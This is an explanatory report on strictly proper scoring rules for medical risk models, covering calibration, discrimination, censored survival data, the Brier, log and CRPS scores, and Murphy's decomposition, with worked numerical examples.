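# Strictly proper scoring rules for risk prediction: judging calibration and discrimination, with and without censored outcomes

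## What a risk model predicts and what can be asked of it

A strictly proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that the true probabilities, and no others, earn the best score on average. In medicine, such forecasts come from risk models, which take facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure or tumour size, and return the probability that the person will have some event by a fixed time, called the horizon. A typical output is a 10% chance of death within five years. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, the ten-year mortality of breast cancer patients and the risk that a hospital patient with COVID deteriorates. Doctors and patients act on these probabilities, so it matters whether they are right, but they are hard to check because nobody can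 observe a risk.

### Risks and outcomes

After five years the patient is either dead or alive, and both outcomes are compatible with a forecast of 10% or 60%. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, point out that a single forecast has only one outcome to compare it with, so statisticians can only check forecasts as a collection.

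Barreñada and colleagues define a predicted risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. One person's true risk is not obvious, because each person belongs to many groups with different event rates. A 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure belongs to the group of 60-year-olds, the group of 60-year-old smokers and any number of narrower groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In practice, we can fix the predictors and the population. "True risk" then means the event rate among people in that population who share the same values of those predictors. Two people with the same true risk can have different outcomes without any forecast being wrong.

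Five-year survival is not a repeatable event, and Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) argue in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that outcomes alone can't reveal whether the probabilities behind them are fractions or all 0s and 1s. Suppose half of a population is certain to have the event and the other half certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell the halves apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone would then fit the observations as well as the truth does, for any analyst with realistic computing power.

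Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 for none, as a stand-in for the true risk. One outcome is a poor substitute, but the average outcome among people with the same features equals their true risk. Every method of judging a risk model relies on this averaging in some form.

Models that perform well on average can give very different estimates for the same patient. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the type of model, the measurements, the hospital and the random sample of training patients, and applied them all to the same 100 women. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of estimates for a single woman spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the models separated malignant from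 benign tumours very well on average. Some of that spread is legitimate, because models trained in Rome and Malmö were estimating event rates in different populations from the one in Leuven, where the test patients were treated. Even so, the spread is a reason not to treat a model's output as a fact about one patient.

### A population with known risks

True risks are hidden in practice, so an invented population in which they are known is a useful example. Half its members have a true one-year risk of 10% and the other half have a risk of 40%, so the average is 25%. Among 2,000 people, the expected number of events is 100 in the lower-risk half and 400 in the higher-risk half. Four models make predictions for these people, and all but the last can distinguish the two halves.

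| Model | Lower-risk half | Higher-risk half | Average predicted risk | Events predicted among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 40% | 25% | 500 |
| Halved risks | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 250 |
| Quartered risks | 2.5% | 10% | 6.25% | 125 |
| Average for everyone | 25% | 25% | 25% | 500 |

The models with halved and quartered risks rank the two groups correctly, but every risk they predict is wrong. With the quartered risks, people whose true risk is 40% are given a prediction of 10%. The model that predicts the average for everyone produces the correct total but does not distinguish between people at higher and lower risk.

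### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event frequencies. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, and each level implies the ones below it.

Mean calibration, the lowest level, compares only the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. The true risks pass, and so does giving everyone the average risk. The halved model fails because it predicts 250 events where 500 occur. A common summary is the ratio of observed to expected events. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of 1.23 for ADNEX, a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant, in 894 women whose data were not used to build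 it. There were therefore 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

Weak calibration adds that the predictions should be neither too spread out nor too bunched together. To check it, researchers fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk p:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds(p)

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk, usually a sign that the model has fitted noise in its training data. Researchers then fix b at 1 and estimate a, the calibration intercept, which should be 0. A negative value means that the model overestimates risk on average. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on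 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

Weak calibration is aptly named, because two numbers can't describe every way in which predictions go wrong. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, is automatically weakly calibrated on the data used to build it, even if it omits an important interaction between predictors.

Moderate calibration is what most people mean by "calibration". It requires, for example, that 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. More generally, if Y is the outcome and p is the predicted risk, the average of Y among people with p = v must equal v for every predicted value v. Gopalan and Hu use this as their definition of perfect calibration, and they note that it is surprisingly easy to achieve because predicting the average for everyone is enough. In the two-group population, that model predicts 25% for all 2,000 people and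 500 of them have the event, so no calibration plot would show a fault.

Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the event rate for every combination of predictor values, so only the true risks satisfy it. Predicting the average risk for everyone fails, since people with a true risk of 10% get a prediction of 25%. Less crude models can also have moderate calibration without strong calibration. In the hierarchy paper, Van Calster, Nieboer and their co-authors simulated a four-predictor model that overstated the effects of two predictors and understated the effects of the other two. Its errors cancelled out among people with the same predicted risk, so the calibration curve was perfect, but the event rates for particular combinations of predictors lay on both sides of the curve.

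Checking strong calibration directly is nearly impossible. Those four predictors, with three values each, make 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the event rate there could only be 0 or 1. The event rates still did not match the predictions with 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, but they did with ten million for each. The paper calls strong calibration utopian and recommends aiming for moderate calibration, with at least 200 events and 200 non-events in the test data.

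### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well predicted risks separate people who have the event from those who do not. It depends only on the order of the predictions. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it.

Halving or quartering all the risks does not change their order, so the true risks, the halved model and the quartered model discriminate equally well. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would seem to need no advanced surgery, yet the AUC would not change. By contrast, a model that gives everyone the average risk is moderately calibrated but has no discrimination.

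Real models show the same difference between discrimination and calibration, in a milder form. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The AUCs alone would not reveal that using NICE Framingham would lead doctors to treat almost twice as many men.

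### When follow-up ends too early

So far every outcome was available at the horizon, but in studies that follow people for years, many are not. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, use a group of 825 women in Edinburgh who were diagnosed with ovarian cancer between January 1990 and December 1999 and followed until the end of December 2000. A woman diagnosed at the start of January 1998 and still alive when follow-up closed would have been followed for three years. We would know that she survived the first year, but her five-year outcome would be missing because we would know only that she died some time after three years.

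An event time is right-censored when follow-up ends before the event, so only a lower limit on that time is known. This can happen because the study closes, or because the person moves away or stops attending.

Let T be the time of the event and C the time at which follow-up would end if no event came first. The data record the earlier of the two and which one it was. The survival function, S(t), is the probability of still being event-free after time t, and the risk at horizon t is 1 − S(t). In the Edinburgh group, five-year survival was 29%, so the five-year risk of death was 71%. A survival model predicts the whole survival function for each person.

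Censoring times also have a distribution. Voinot, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis*, write G(t) for the probability that the censoring time is t or later. G must stay above zero up to the horizon. If every participant's follow-up ended within four years, no method could recover the five-year risk from the data without further assumptions. The remedy is to choose an earlier horizon.

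Counting censored people as survivors gives the wrong risk, and so does dropping them. Suppose 100 people enter a study and 20 die within three years. Follow-up then ends for 40 of the 80 survivors because they joined late. Of the 40 who remain, 10 die by year five. Another 10 die among the 40 who left, but the study doesn't record those deaths. The true five-year risk is 40%. Counting the 40 leavers as survivors gives 30 deaths in 100 people, or 30%. Dropping them gives 30 deaths in 60 people, or 50%, because it removes half of the people who survived the first three years but none of those who died in that time.

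The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the chances of surviving successive periods and includes each person for as long as they are followed. Survival to year three is 80 in 100, and survival from there to year five is 30 in 40. Survival to year five is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which gives the correct risk of 40%.

It gives the correct answer because the leavers were just like the people who stayed. Had the leavers been sicker, with 20 deaths among them in place of 10, the true risk would have been 50%, the recorded data would have been identical and the estimate would still have been 40%. So everything depends on why follow-up ends. For the woman in Edinburgh there are three possibilities:

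- **Independent censoring.** Her follow-up ended for reasons unrelated to her prognosis or to any of her predictors. People censored at a given time are then representative of everyone still under observation.
- **Covariate-dependent censoring.** Her follow-up ended for reasons connected with her prognosis, but only through facts on record. Voinot and colleagues give the example of treated patients who withdraw because of side effects. Among people with the same treatment and the same recorded characteristics, those who leave still resemble those who stay.
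- **Dependent censoring.** She stopped attending because her health was failing in a way that no recorded predictor captures. Even among people who look alike on paper, those who leave then differ from those who stay.

Even censoring at a closing date can be related to event times. If treatment improved during the 1990s, women diagnosed later would have had better prospects and shorter follow-up, and censoring would be independent only among women diagnosed at about the same time. According to Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, researchers commonly estimate the censoring distribution with the Kaplan–Meier method, which assumes that censoring does not depend on the predictors. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that the data generally cannot settle whether event and censoring times are related, so the assumption has to come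 from knowledge of the study. *Position* uses "random" for what this report calls independent censoring, and "independent" for covariate-dependent censoring.

Death from another cause raises a separate problem, called competing risks. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, 2025) describes these as other events that prevent the main one. For example, a woman who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of ovarian cancer.

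### Which way a score runs

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast and the outcome that followed. A model's score is usually the average of these numbers over the people in a test set. Only some rules reward true probabilities. Authors differ over the sign, so the best model has the highest score in some papers and the lowest in others. From here on, this report treats every scoring rule as a loss, so lower scores are better.

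## What makes a scoring rule strictly proper

Take one patient whose true five-year risk of death is p, and a model that predicts a risk of q. A scoring rule S gives one loss if the patient dies, S(q, 1), and another if the patient survives, S(q, 0). Death has probability p, so the expected loss is

L(q, p) = p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true risk, whatever the true risk is. In symbols, L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for all p and q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. It is improper if, for some true risk, a wrong forecast has a lower expected loss than the truth. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the same definition for outcomes of any kind, with whole probability distributions in place of p and q.

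### A property of averages

A strictly proper rule can still give a wrong forecast the better score on a particular patient. Suppose the true risk of death is 10%, one model predicts 10% and another predicts 60%. The Brier score is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. If the patient dies, the scores are 0.81 for the correct model and 0.16 for the wrong one. If the patient survives, they are 0.01 and 0.36. Nine in ten such patients survive, so the expected scores are 0.09 for the correct model and 0.34 for the wrong one.

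Test sets contain patients with different risks. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) shows that an average of proper scores is still proper, because each patient's expected loss is lowest at that patient's true risk. Waghmare and Ziegel give the stronger result that a rule is strictly proper exactly when only a strongly calibrated model, one that gives everyone their true risk, has the lowest expected score over a population.

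With few patients, a wrong model can score better than the true one by chance. Lindgren simulated 20 observations from a known model and fitted several others to them. On those observations, the true model had a mean squared error of 1.430, compared with 1.216 for a fitted model of the right form and 1.248 for one that ignored the predictor. Both fitted models had lower errors because they had adapted to the random values in the sample. On 2,000 new observations, the true model had the lowest error of the three, at 6.684, compared with 6.990 for the fitted model of the right form and 8.291 for the one that ignored the predictor.

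"Proper" alone is a weak requirement. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a rule that gives every forecast a loss of 1, whatever happens, is proper. Forecasting the true probabilities can't give a worse loss than any other forecast, because all forecasts get the same loss.

A more realistic example is the zero-one score, which counts a mistake whenever the outcome with the higher predicted probability fails to occur. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, every forecast below 50% has an expected loss of 0.3, so a prediction of 1% scores as well as the correct one. In the population with known risks of 10% and 40%, the true risks, the halved risks, the quartered risks and the average risk assigned to everyone would all have the same expected loss.

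### The Brier score and the log score

For the Brier score the expected loss is

L(q, p) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Differentiating the expected loss with respect to q, with p held fixed, gives −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This derivative is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p and positive when q is above p. The expected loss therefore falls until the forecast q reaches the true risk p and rises after that, so every other forecast has a higher expected loss.

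The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so its expected loss is

L(q, p) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), or (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. If p is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero and the loss is lowest at q = p.

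If the true risk is 30%, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for the correct forecast, 0.22 for a forecast of 20% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The expected log scores for the same forecasts, using natural logarithms, are 0.611, 0.639 and 0.693.

### Why absolute error fails

Absolute error looks like a harmless alternative to the Brier score. It gives a loss of 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. The expected loss is

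L(q, p) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

The expected absolute error is a straight line in the forecast q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1 unless the line is flat. When the true risk p is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is 0.42 for the correct forecast and 0.3 for a forecast of 0. The best forecast is 0 for any risk below a half and 1 for any risk above a half. When the risk is exactly a half, all forecasts have the same expected loss.

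This can mislead badly, as the invented population shows. The table gives the expected loss per person for the four earlier models and for one that predicts zero risk for everyone.

| Model | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.165 | 0.499 | 0.330 |
| Halved risks | 0.186 | 0.562 | 0.290 |
| Quartered risks | 0.213 | 0.688 | 0.270 |
| Average for everyone | 0.188 | 0.562 | 0.375 |
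| Zero for everyone | 0.250 | infinite | 0.250 |

The Brier and log scores are lowest when the predicted risks equal the true risks. Absolute error falls as the predictions shrink, and it is lowest when the model predicts zero risk for all 2,000 people, even though 500 of them will have the event.

Absolute error is a sensible loss for forecasts of a median, but it is a mistake to score a probability with it, because a probability is a mean. Lindgren shows that expected absolute error is lowest when the forecaster reports the median of the outcome, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. For a yes-or-no event with a risk of 30%, the median outcome is 0, so a forecast of 0 has a lower expected error than the true risk.

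The linear score, another plausible rule, fails for a related reason. It is the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals 1 minus the absolute error. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the linear score is also improper for continuous outcomes. If a quantity follows the standard normal distribution, a forecaster gets a better expected linear score by claiming that it certainly lies within 0.8 of zero than by reporting the true distribution. The quantity will fall outside that range about 42% of the time.

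Lindgren describes an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecast's variance as a penalty. The sum resembles the textbook formula "bias squared plus variance", but its expected value is lowest when the forecaster claims to have no uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability q, the variance is q(1 − q). Adding it to the Brier score gives the absolute error: q² + q(1 − q) = q when the event does not happen, and (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q when it does.

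### Making honest forecasts pay

The theory began with weather forecasters. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that they would focus more on the scoring scheme than on the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he complained that forecasters end up "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that would give them no reason to forecast anything other than what they believed.

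Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score of the version used here. Brier's example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.44 with a 20% chance every time. Brier added that anyone who tried to beat the system by forecasting only 0% or 100% would soon find that it did not work.

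Sources differ slightly on who proved what. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with showing that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Border notes that this is the usual account but finds Brier's argument hard to follow, and credits I. J. Good with proving that the log score is strictly proper. Good presented the idea in a lecture in September 1951 and published it the next year. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), a reprint of that paper, describes it as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and mentions a connection with information theory.

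The formulas above also apply when p is the risk a forecaster believes, so under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster expects the best score from reporting p. This assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Someone who gets a prize for finishing first may do better by reporting a risk they don't believe.

The same calculation applies to fitting a model by finding the parameters that give the lowest average score on the training data. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that strict propriety justifies minimizing the score because, if the true distribution is among the candidates, it alone has the lowest expected score.

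### Where proper rules come from

Brier and Good each found one strictly proper rule. John McCarthy found the general pattern in 1956 but, according to Border, gave no proof. Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971 as a way to draw out people's personal probabilities, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a version that covers outcomes of any kind.

For a yes-or-no event with true risk p, the expected loss of a fixed forecast q is a straight line in p, running from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. Each forecast has its own line, and the height of the lowest line at a given p is the best achievable expected loss. These lowest heights form a concave curve H(p), meaning one that never bends upwards. When the rule is proper, the line for forecast q touches the curve at p = q, because q is a best forecast when the true risk is q.

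We can also start with a curve and build a rule. Choose any concave curve H, draw the tangent at q, and take the heights of its two ends as the scores:

S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

S(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

If the true risk is p, the expected loss of forecast q is the height at p of the tangent at q, which is H(q) + (p − q)H′(q), where H′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. A tangent to a concave curve never passes below the curve, so no forecast has a lower expected loss than H(p). Forecasting p gives exactly H(p), so the rule is proper. If the curve is strictly concave, with no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

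By Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, every proper rule comes from a concave curve in this way, subject to technical conditions, and every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly concave one. They treat scores as rewards, so their signs are reversed and their curve is convex. The theorem also covers rules like the log score, which give an infinite loss when a forecast assigns probability zero to something that then happens.

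Any strictly concave curve H gives a strictly proper rule with loss S(q, y) = H(q) + (y − q)H′(q), where q is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The curve H(p) = p(1 − p) gives S(q, 1) = (1 − q)² and S(q, 0) = q², which is the Brier score. The curve H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the log score. The curve H(p) = −√(p² + (1 − p)²) gives the spherical score, in which the loss is minus the forecast probability of the observed outcome, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). There are infinitely many strictly concave curves, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules.

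Rules that are not strictly proper also fit this picture. For the constant score, H is a flat line. For the zero-one score, H has two straight sides that meet in a peak at one half, and forecasts of 10% and 40% have the same expected loss because they lie on the same side. Absolute error fails for a different reason. Its expected loss when the forecast equals the true risk p is 2p(1 − p), which is strictly concave, but the lines that give each forecast's expected loss are not tangent to that curve. At p = 0.3, the curve has a slope of 0.8 and the line for a forecast of 0.3 has a slope of 0.4, so the line crosses below the curve. When the true risk is 35%, a forecast of 30% therefore has a lower expected loss than a forecast of 35%. Using the tangents to 2p(1 − p) instead would give twice the Brier score.

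### Entropy and divergence

Statisticians call H(p) the entropy of the rule. It is the expected loss when the forecast equals the true risk p, and it is usually above zero because knowing the risk doesn't usually determine the outcome. For the Brier score, H(p) is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the risk is 50%. For the log score, H(p) is Shannon entropy from information theory, and its largest value is log 2, or about 0.693. Both are zero when the outcome is certain.

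The divergence is the extra expected loss from forecasting q when the truth is p:

d(q, p) = L(q, p) − H(p)

In the picture, the divergence is the gap between the tangent at q and the curve, measured at p. For the Brier score, the expected loss expands to p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is the entropy, so the divergence is (p − q)².

For the log score, subtracting the entropy leaves

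d(q, p) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, because log x is never greater than x − 1. Applying that inequality to q/p and to (1 − q)/(1 − p) shows that the divergence is at least p − q + (1 − p) − (1 − q), which is zero. The divergence equals zero only when both ratios are 1, that is, when q = p. Lindgren uses the same divergence to show that the log score is strictly proper for continuous outcomes.

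The Brier penalty depends only on the size of the error. Predicting 10% when the true probability is 40% gives a penalty of 0.09, and so does predicting 40% when the true probability is 10%. The log penalties for those errors are 0.311 and 0.226. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, for a yes-or-no event, a proper rule's penalty can stay the same when truth and forecast are swapped only if it is a multiple of the squared difference between them.

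We can't calculate the entropy or the divergence for a real patient because we don't know the patient's true risk, but we can still compare models. If two models make predictions for the same patients, the entropy is the same for both and cancels, so the difference in their expected scores is exactly the difference in their average divergence.

The part of the expected score that remains even when a model gives the true risks does not cancel when models are compared on different patients. If a model gives the true risk, its expected Brier score is 0.0099 for an event with a 1% risk and 0.25 for an event with a 50% risk. The first score is lower because the event is easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery describe the usual remedy, a skill score, which rescales a model's score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. A proper score stays proper if it is multiplied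 by a fixed positive number or if something that depends only on the outcome is added, but generally not if it is divided by a reference score calculated from the same outcomes. They report that, for the Brier skill score, the advantage of forecasting something other than one's true belief shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Forecasts of a whole distribution

Some models predict a probability distribution for the time of an event. Scoring only the mean of that distribution with squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because a model with the correct mean and the wrong spread gets the same expected score as the true distribution. For a yes-or-no event, the same rule is strictly proper, because the mean is the risk, which determines the whole distribution.

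The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution. Let F(t) be the predicted probability that the event happens by time t, and let y be the time at which it does happen. The score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the event has happened by time t and 0 otherwise. At each t, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the event happen by time t?". The CRPS adds up those Brier scores over every possible horizon.

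Its strict propriety follows from the same algebra as before. If G(t) is the true probability of an event by time t, Lindgren shows that the expected score is

∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt + ∫ G(t)(1 − G(t)) dt

The first integral is the divergence, which is zero only when the predicted distribution is the true one. The second is the entropy, which the forecaster can't change. Gneiting and Raftery note that strictness requires distributions with a finite mean.

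Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of dying at exactly two years and a 50% chance of dying at exactly six, and the patient dies at four. F(t) is 0.5 between years two and six, so the squared difference is 0.25 throughout those four years and the score is 1. A model that was certain of death at two years would score 2. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome (years here), and for a forecast of a single time it equals the absolute error. An unsure forecaster still gets a better expected score by reporting the full distribution, so the CRPS avoids the problem with absolute error.

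The log score for a continuous outcome is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the observed time, and it ignores the rest of the forecast. If a patient dies in the third year, a model that put all its probability on the second year gets the same log score as one that put it all on the first. The CRPS gives the model that chose the second year a better score. Gneiting and Raftery report a dispute over which rule is right. The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo argued that only the predicted density at the observed value should count, and showed that the log score is essentially the only proper rule with that property. Atmospheric scientists wanted a rule that also rewards forecasts for being close to the observed value. The dispute has no mathematical answer, since both rules are strictly proper.

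When a continuous quantity is recorded in rounded units, a forecaster can also get an excellent log score by putting very tall, thin spikes of density on the values that the data can take. Gneiting and Raftery say that this happened in a prediction contest in Southampton in 2005. The same could happen with survival times recorded in whole months. Both scores, as defined here, also need the exact event time, which is unknown for a censored patient.

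### When strictly proper rules disagree

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model predicts a risk of 0.001 for a patient who then has the event, the Brier loss is 0.998 and the log loss is 6.9. If the model had predicted 0.1, the losses would have been 0.81 and 2.3. Making the forecast a hundred times smaller adds less than a quarter to the Brier loss but triples the log loss. A forecast of exactly 0 would have a Brier loss of 1 and an infinite log loss, so one such patient would make the model's average log loss infinite, however good its other predictions were.

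This difference matters for rare events. Suppose patients have a true risk of 1% and a model predicts 0.1%. The expected Brier score is 0.009900 for a prediction of 1% and 0.009981 for a prediction of 0.1%, an increase of less than 1%. The expected log score rises from 0.056 to 0.070, an increase of 25%. The log score is therefore much better at detecting a tenfold error in a small risk, but it is also much more sensitive to a single surprising outcome or recording error.

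For any proper rule with a smooth curve H, the slope of the expected loss is (q − p) × w(q), where w(q) is minus the second derivative of H. For the Brier score, w(q) is always 2. For the log score, it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a forecast of 50% and about 101 at a forecast of 1%. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide from the scoringrules software project, interprets w(q) as weights on different trade-offs between predicting too high and too low.

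Since w(q) is positive, the expected loss rises as the forecast moves away from the truth in either direction. If two forecasts err on the same side, the one nearer the truth therefore has the lower expected loss under every strictly proper rule of this kind. For example, halving the risks in the two-group population always gives a lower expected loss than quartering them. Rules can rank two models differently when the models err on opposite sides of the truth, or when one model is better for some patients and worse for others.

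Suppose the true risk is 10%, model A predicts 1% and model B predicts 25%. The expected Brier score is 0.098 for A and 0.113 for B, while the expected log score is 0.470 for A and 0.398 for B. Lower is better for both scores, so the Brier score favors A and the log score favors B. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because these are already averages over infinitely many patients. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true risks have a better expected score than any other predictions, so two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect models differently.

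Waghmare and Ziegel regard this as unavoidable and conclude that researchers should choose the rule to suit the application. In this example, if doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, model A leads to the right decision, but model B leads them to treat patients who should not be treated. If the threshold is 5%, model B leads to the right decision, but model A leads them to miss patients who should be treated.

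## How a proper score combines calibration and discrimination

If one model has a lower Brier score than another, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it is better calibrated, better at separating high-risk from low-risk people, or both. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that splits the Brier score into three parts: one for calibration, one for discrimination, and one that depends only on the population. A similar formula holds for every proper score.

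### Murphy's decomposition

Let q be a predicted risk, c the event rate among the people to whom the model gives that prediction, and m the event rate in the whole population. With the halved risks, for example, people with a predicted risk of 20% have an event rate of 40%, so q is 0.2 and c is 0.4.

The split of the expected Brier score into divergence and entropy also works for this group, with c in place of one person's true risk. The group's average Brier score is therefore

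(q − c)² + c(1 − c)

Averaging over everyone in the population gives

Brier score = average of (q − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this step to Sanders, another meteorologist. Murphy went further and split the second term. The average of c over the population is m, so the average of c² is m² plus the variance of c, which is the average of (c − m)². It follows that

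average of c(1 − c) = m(1 − m) − average of (c − m)²

and the full decomposition is

Brier score = average of (q − c)² − average of (c − m)² + m(1 − m)

or, in words, miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the event rate among people who get that prediction. It is zero only if the model has moderate calibration.

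Resolution is the variance of the event rates across the predictions. It is zero if the event rate is the same whatever the model predicts. It is largest, and equal to the uncertainty, if everyone given the same prediction has the same outcome. Resolution has a minus sign because separating people better lowers the score.

Uncertainty is the Brier score of a model that predicts the overall event rate for everyone. It is the same for every model tested on the same population.

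Resolution is the part of the score that corresponds to discrimination, but it does not depend on the order of the predictions. Suppose a model swapped the risks of the two groups in our invented population, predicting 40% for people whose risk is 10% and 10% for people whose risk is 40%. It would rank the groups in the wrong order, but its resolution would equal that of the true risks because it would still separate the same two groups. The mistake would appear in the miscalibration term, which would be 0.3² = 0.09 because every prediction is off by 0.3.

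The names vary between fields. Weather forecasters call the miscalibration term "reliability", although a high value means the forecasts are unreliable. Waghmare and Ziegel use "discrimination ability" for resolution. "Sharpness" is the most confusing term. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* uses it for the average of c(1 − c), where lower is better, while *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for resolution, where higher is better.

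### The general form

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the result to any strictly proper score for an outcome with finitely many possible values. With H for the entropy of the rule and d for its divergence, people who get the prediction q have an average score of H(c) + d(q, c). If the model predicted m for everyone, the same people would have an average score of H(c) + d(m, c), and the average over the whole population would be H(m), because the expected loss of a fixed forecast is a straight line in the event rate. The average of H(c) must therefore be H(m) minus the average of d(m, c), which gives

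expected score = average of d(q, c) − average of d(m, c) + H(m)

For the Brier score, d is a squared difference and this is Murphy's formula.

Murphy's original derivation was long and used repeated quadratic equations and geometrical arguments. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter one that needs only the scores of three sets of predictions: the model's own, a recalibrated set in which everyone gets c, and a reference set in which everyone gets m.

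- Miscalibration is the model's score minus the recalibrated score.
- Resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score.
- Uncertainty is the reference score.

Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if we corrected the predictions without separating people any further. Resolution is how much lower the corrected predictions would score than predicting the overall event rate for everyone.

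Bröcker also proved that discarding information cannot increase resolution. If we can calculate model A's predictions from model B's, for instance by rounding them, A has no more resolution than B under any strictly proper score.

### The four models again

In the two-group population, the overall event rate is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for the Brier score and 0.5623 for the log score. The true, halved and quartered risks all split people into the same two groups, with event rates of 10% and 40%. Both rates are 0.15 from the overall rate, so all three models have a Brier resolution of 0.15² = 0.0225. The table gives the terms that differ between models, rounded to four decimal places.

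| Model | Brier miscalibration | Brier resolution | Brier score | Log miscalibration | Log resolution | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1650 | 0 | 0.0633 | 0.4990 |
| Halved risks | 0.0213 | 0.0225 | 0.1863 | 0.0627 | 0.0633 | 0.5617 |
| Average for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.5623 |
| Quartered risks | 0.0478 | 0.0225 | 0.2128 | 0.1889 | 0.0633 | 0.6880 |

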